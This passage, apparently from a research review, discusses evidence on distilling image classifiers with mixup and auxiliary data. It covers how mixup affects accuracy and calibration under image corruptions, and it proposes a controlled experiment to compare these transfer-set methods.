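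The evidence on distillation with mixup under corruption comes from a single teacher. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (2023) distilled a ResNet into a much smaller network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on four of the 15 corruption types: frost, snow, Gaussian blur and motion blur. Distillation with mixup gave better accuracy and ECE than plain distillation, and on snow and frost the mixup student also beat its teacher on both measures. CutMix also improved on plain distillation, but cutting out patches did not work well, because it can remove the important part of the image. A single teacher has no disagreement to pass on, so these gains must come from something else, such as the larger number of distinct inputs or lower overall confidence.

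*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared students distilled with mixup to their single teachers. Students of accurate but overconfident teachers kept the accuracy and were better calibrated, while students of well-calibrated teachers mostly matched their teachers' calibration. This is consistent with mixup lowering confidence where it is too high, and temperature scaling could achieve much of the same effect on clean images.

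### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared auxiliary data, perturbations and mixup for the same ensemble under the same shift, even in 2025 and 2026. The rerun by Penso and colleagues comes closest because it compared all three, but the ECE figures from that comparison are for ordinary test images. Malinin and colleagues also measured ECE with auxiliary data only on familiar images, where the auxiliary data did not reliably improve it. It is therefore still unknown whether auxiliary photographs improve calibration on corrupted images.

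Combining the published figures doesn't answer the question either, because the studies use different networks, ensemble sizes and distillation temperatures, and the single-teacher mixup study covers only four corruption types.

A useful experiment would use the same kind of student, the same teachers and the same number of teacher predictions for each transfer set. It would measure accuracy, ECE and Brier score at each corruption strength without temperature scaling, with a temperature fitted on clean images, and with one fitted on pixelated images. The auxiliary images should include both sharp and degraded ones, because ordinary photographs of other objects may teach a student little about blur.
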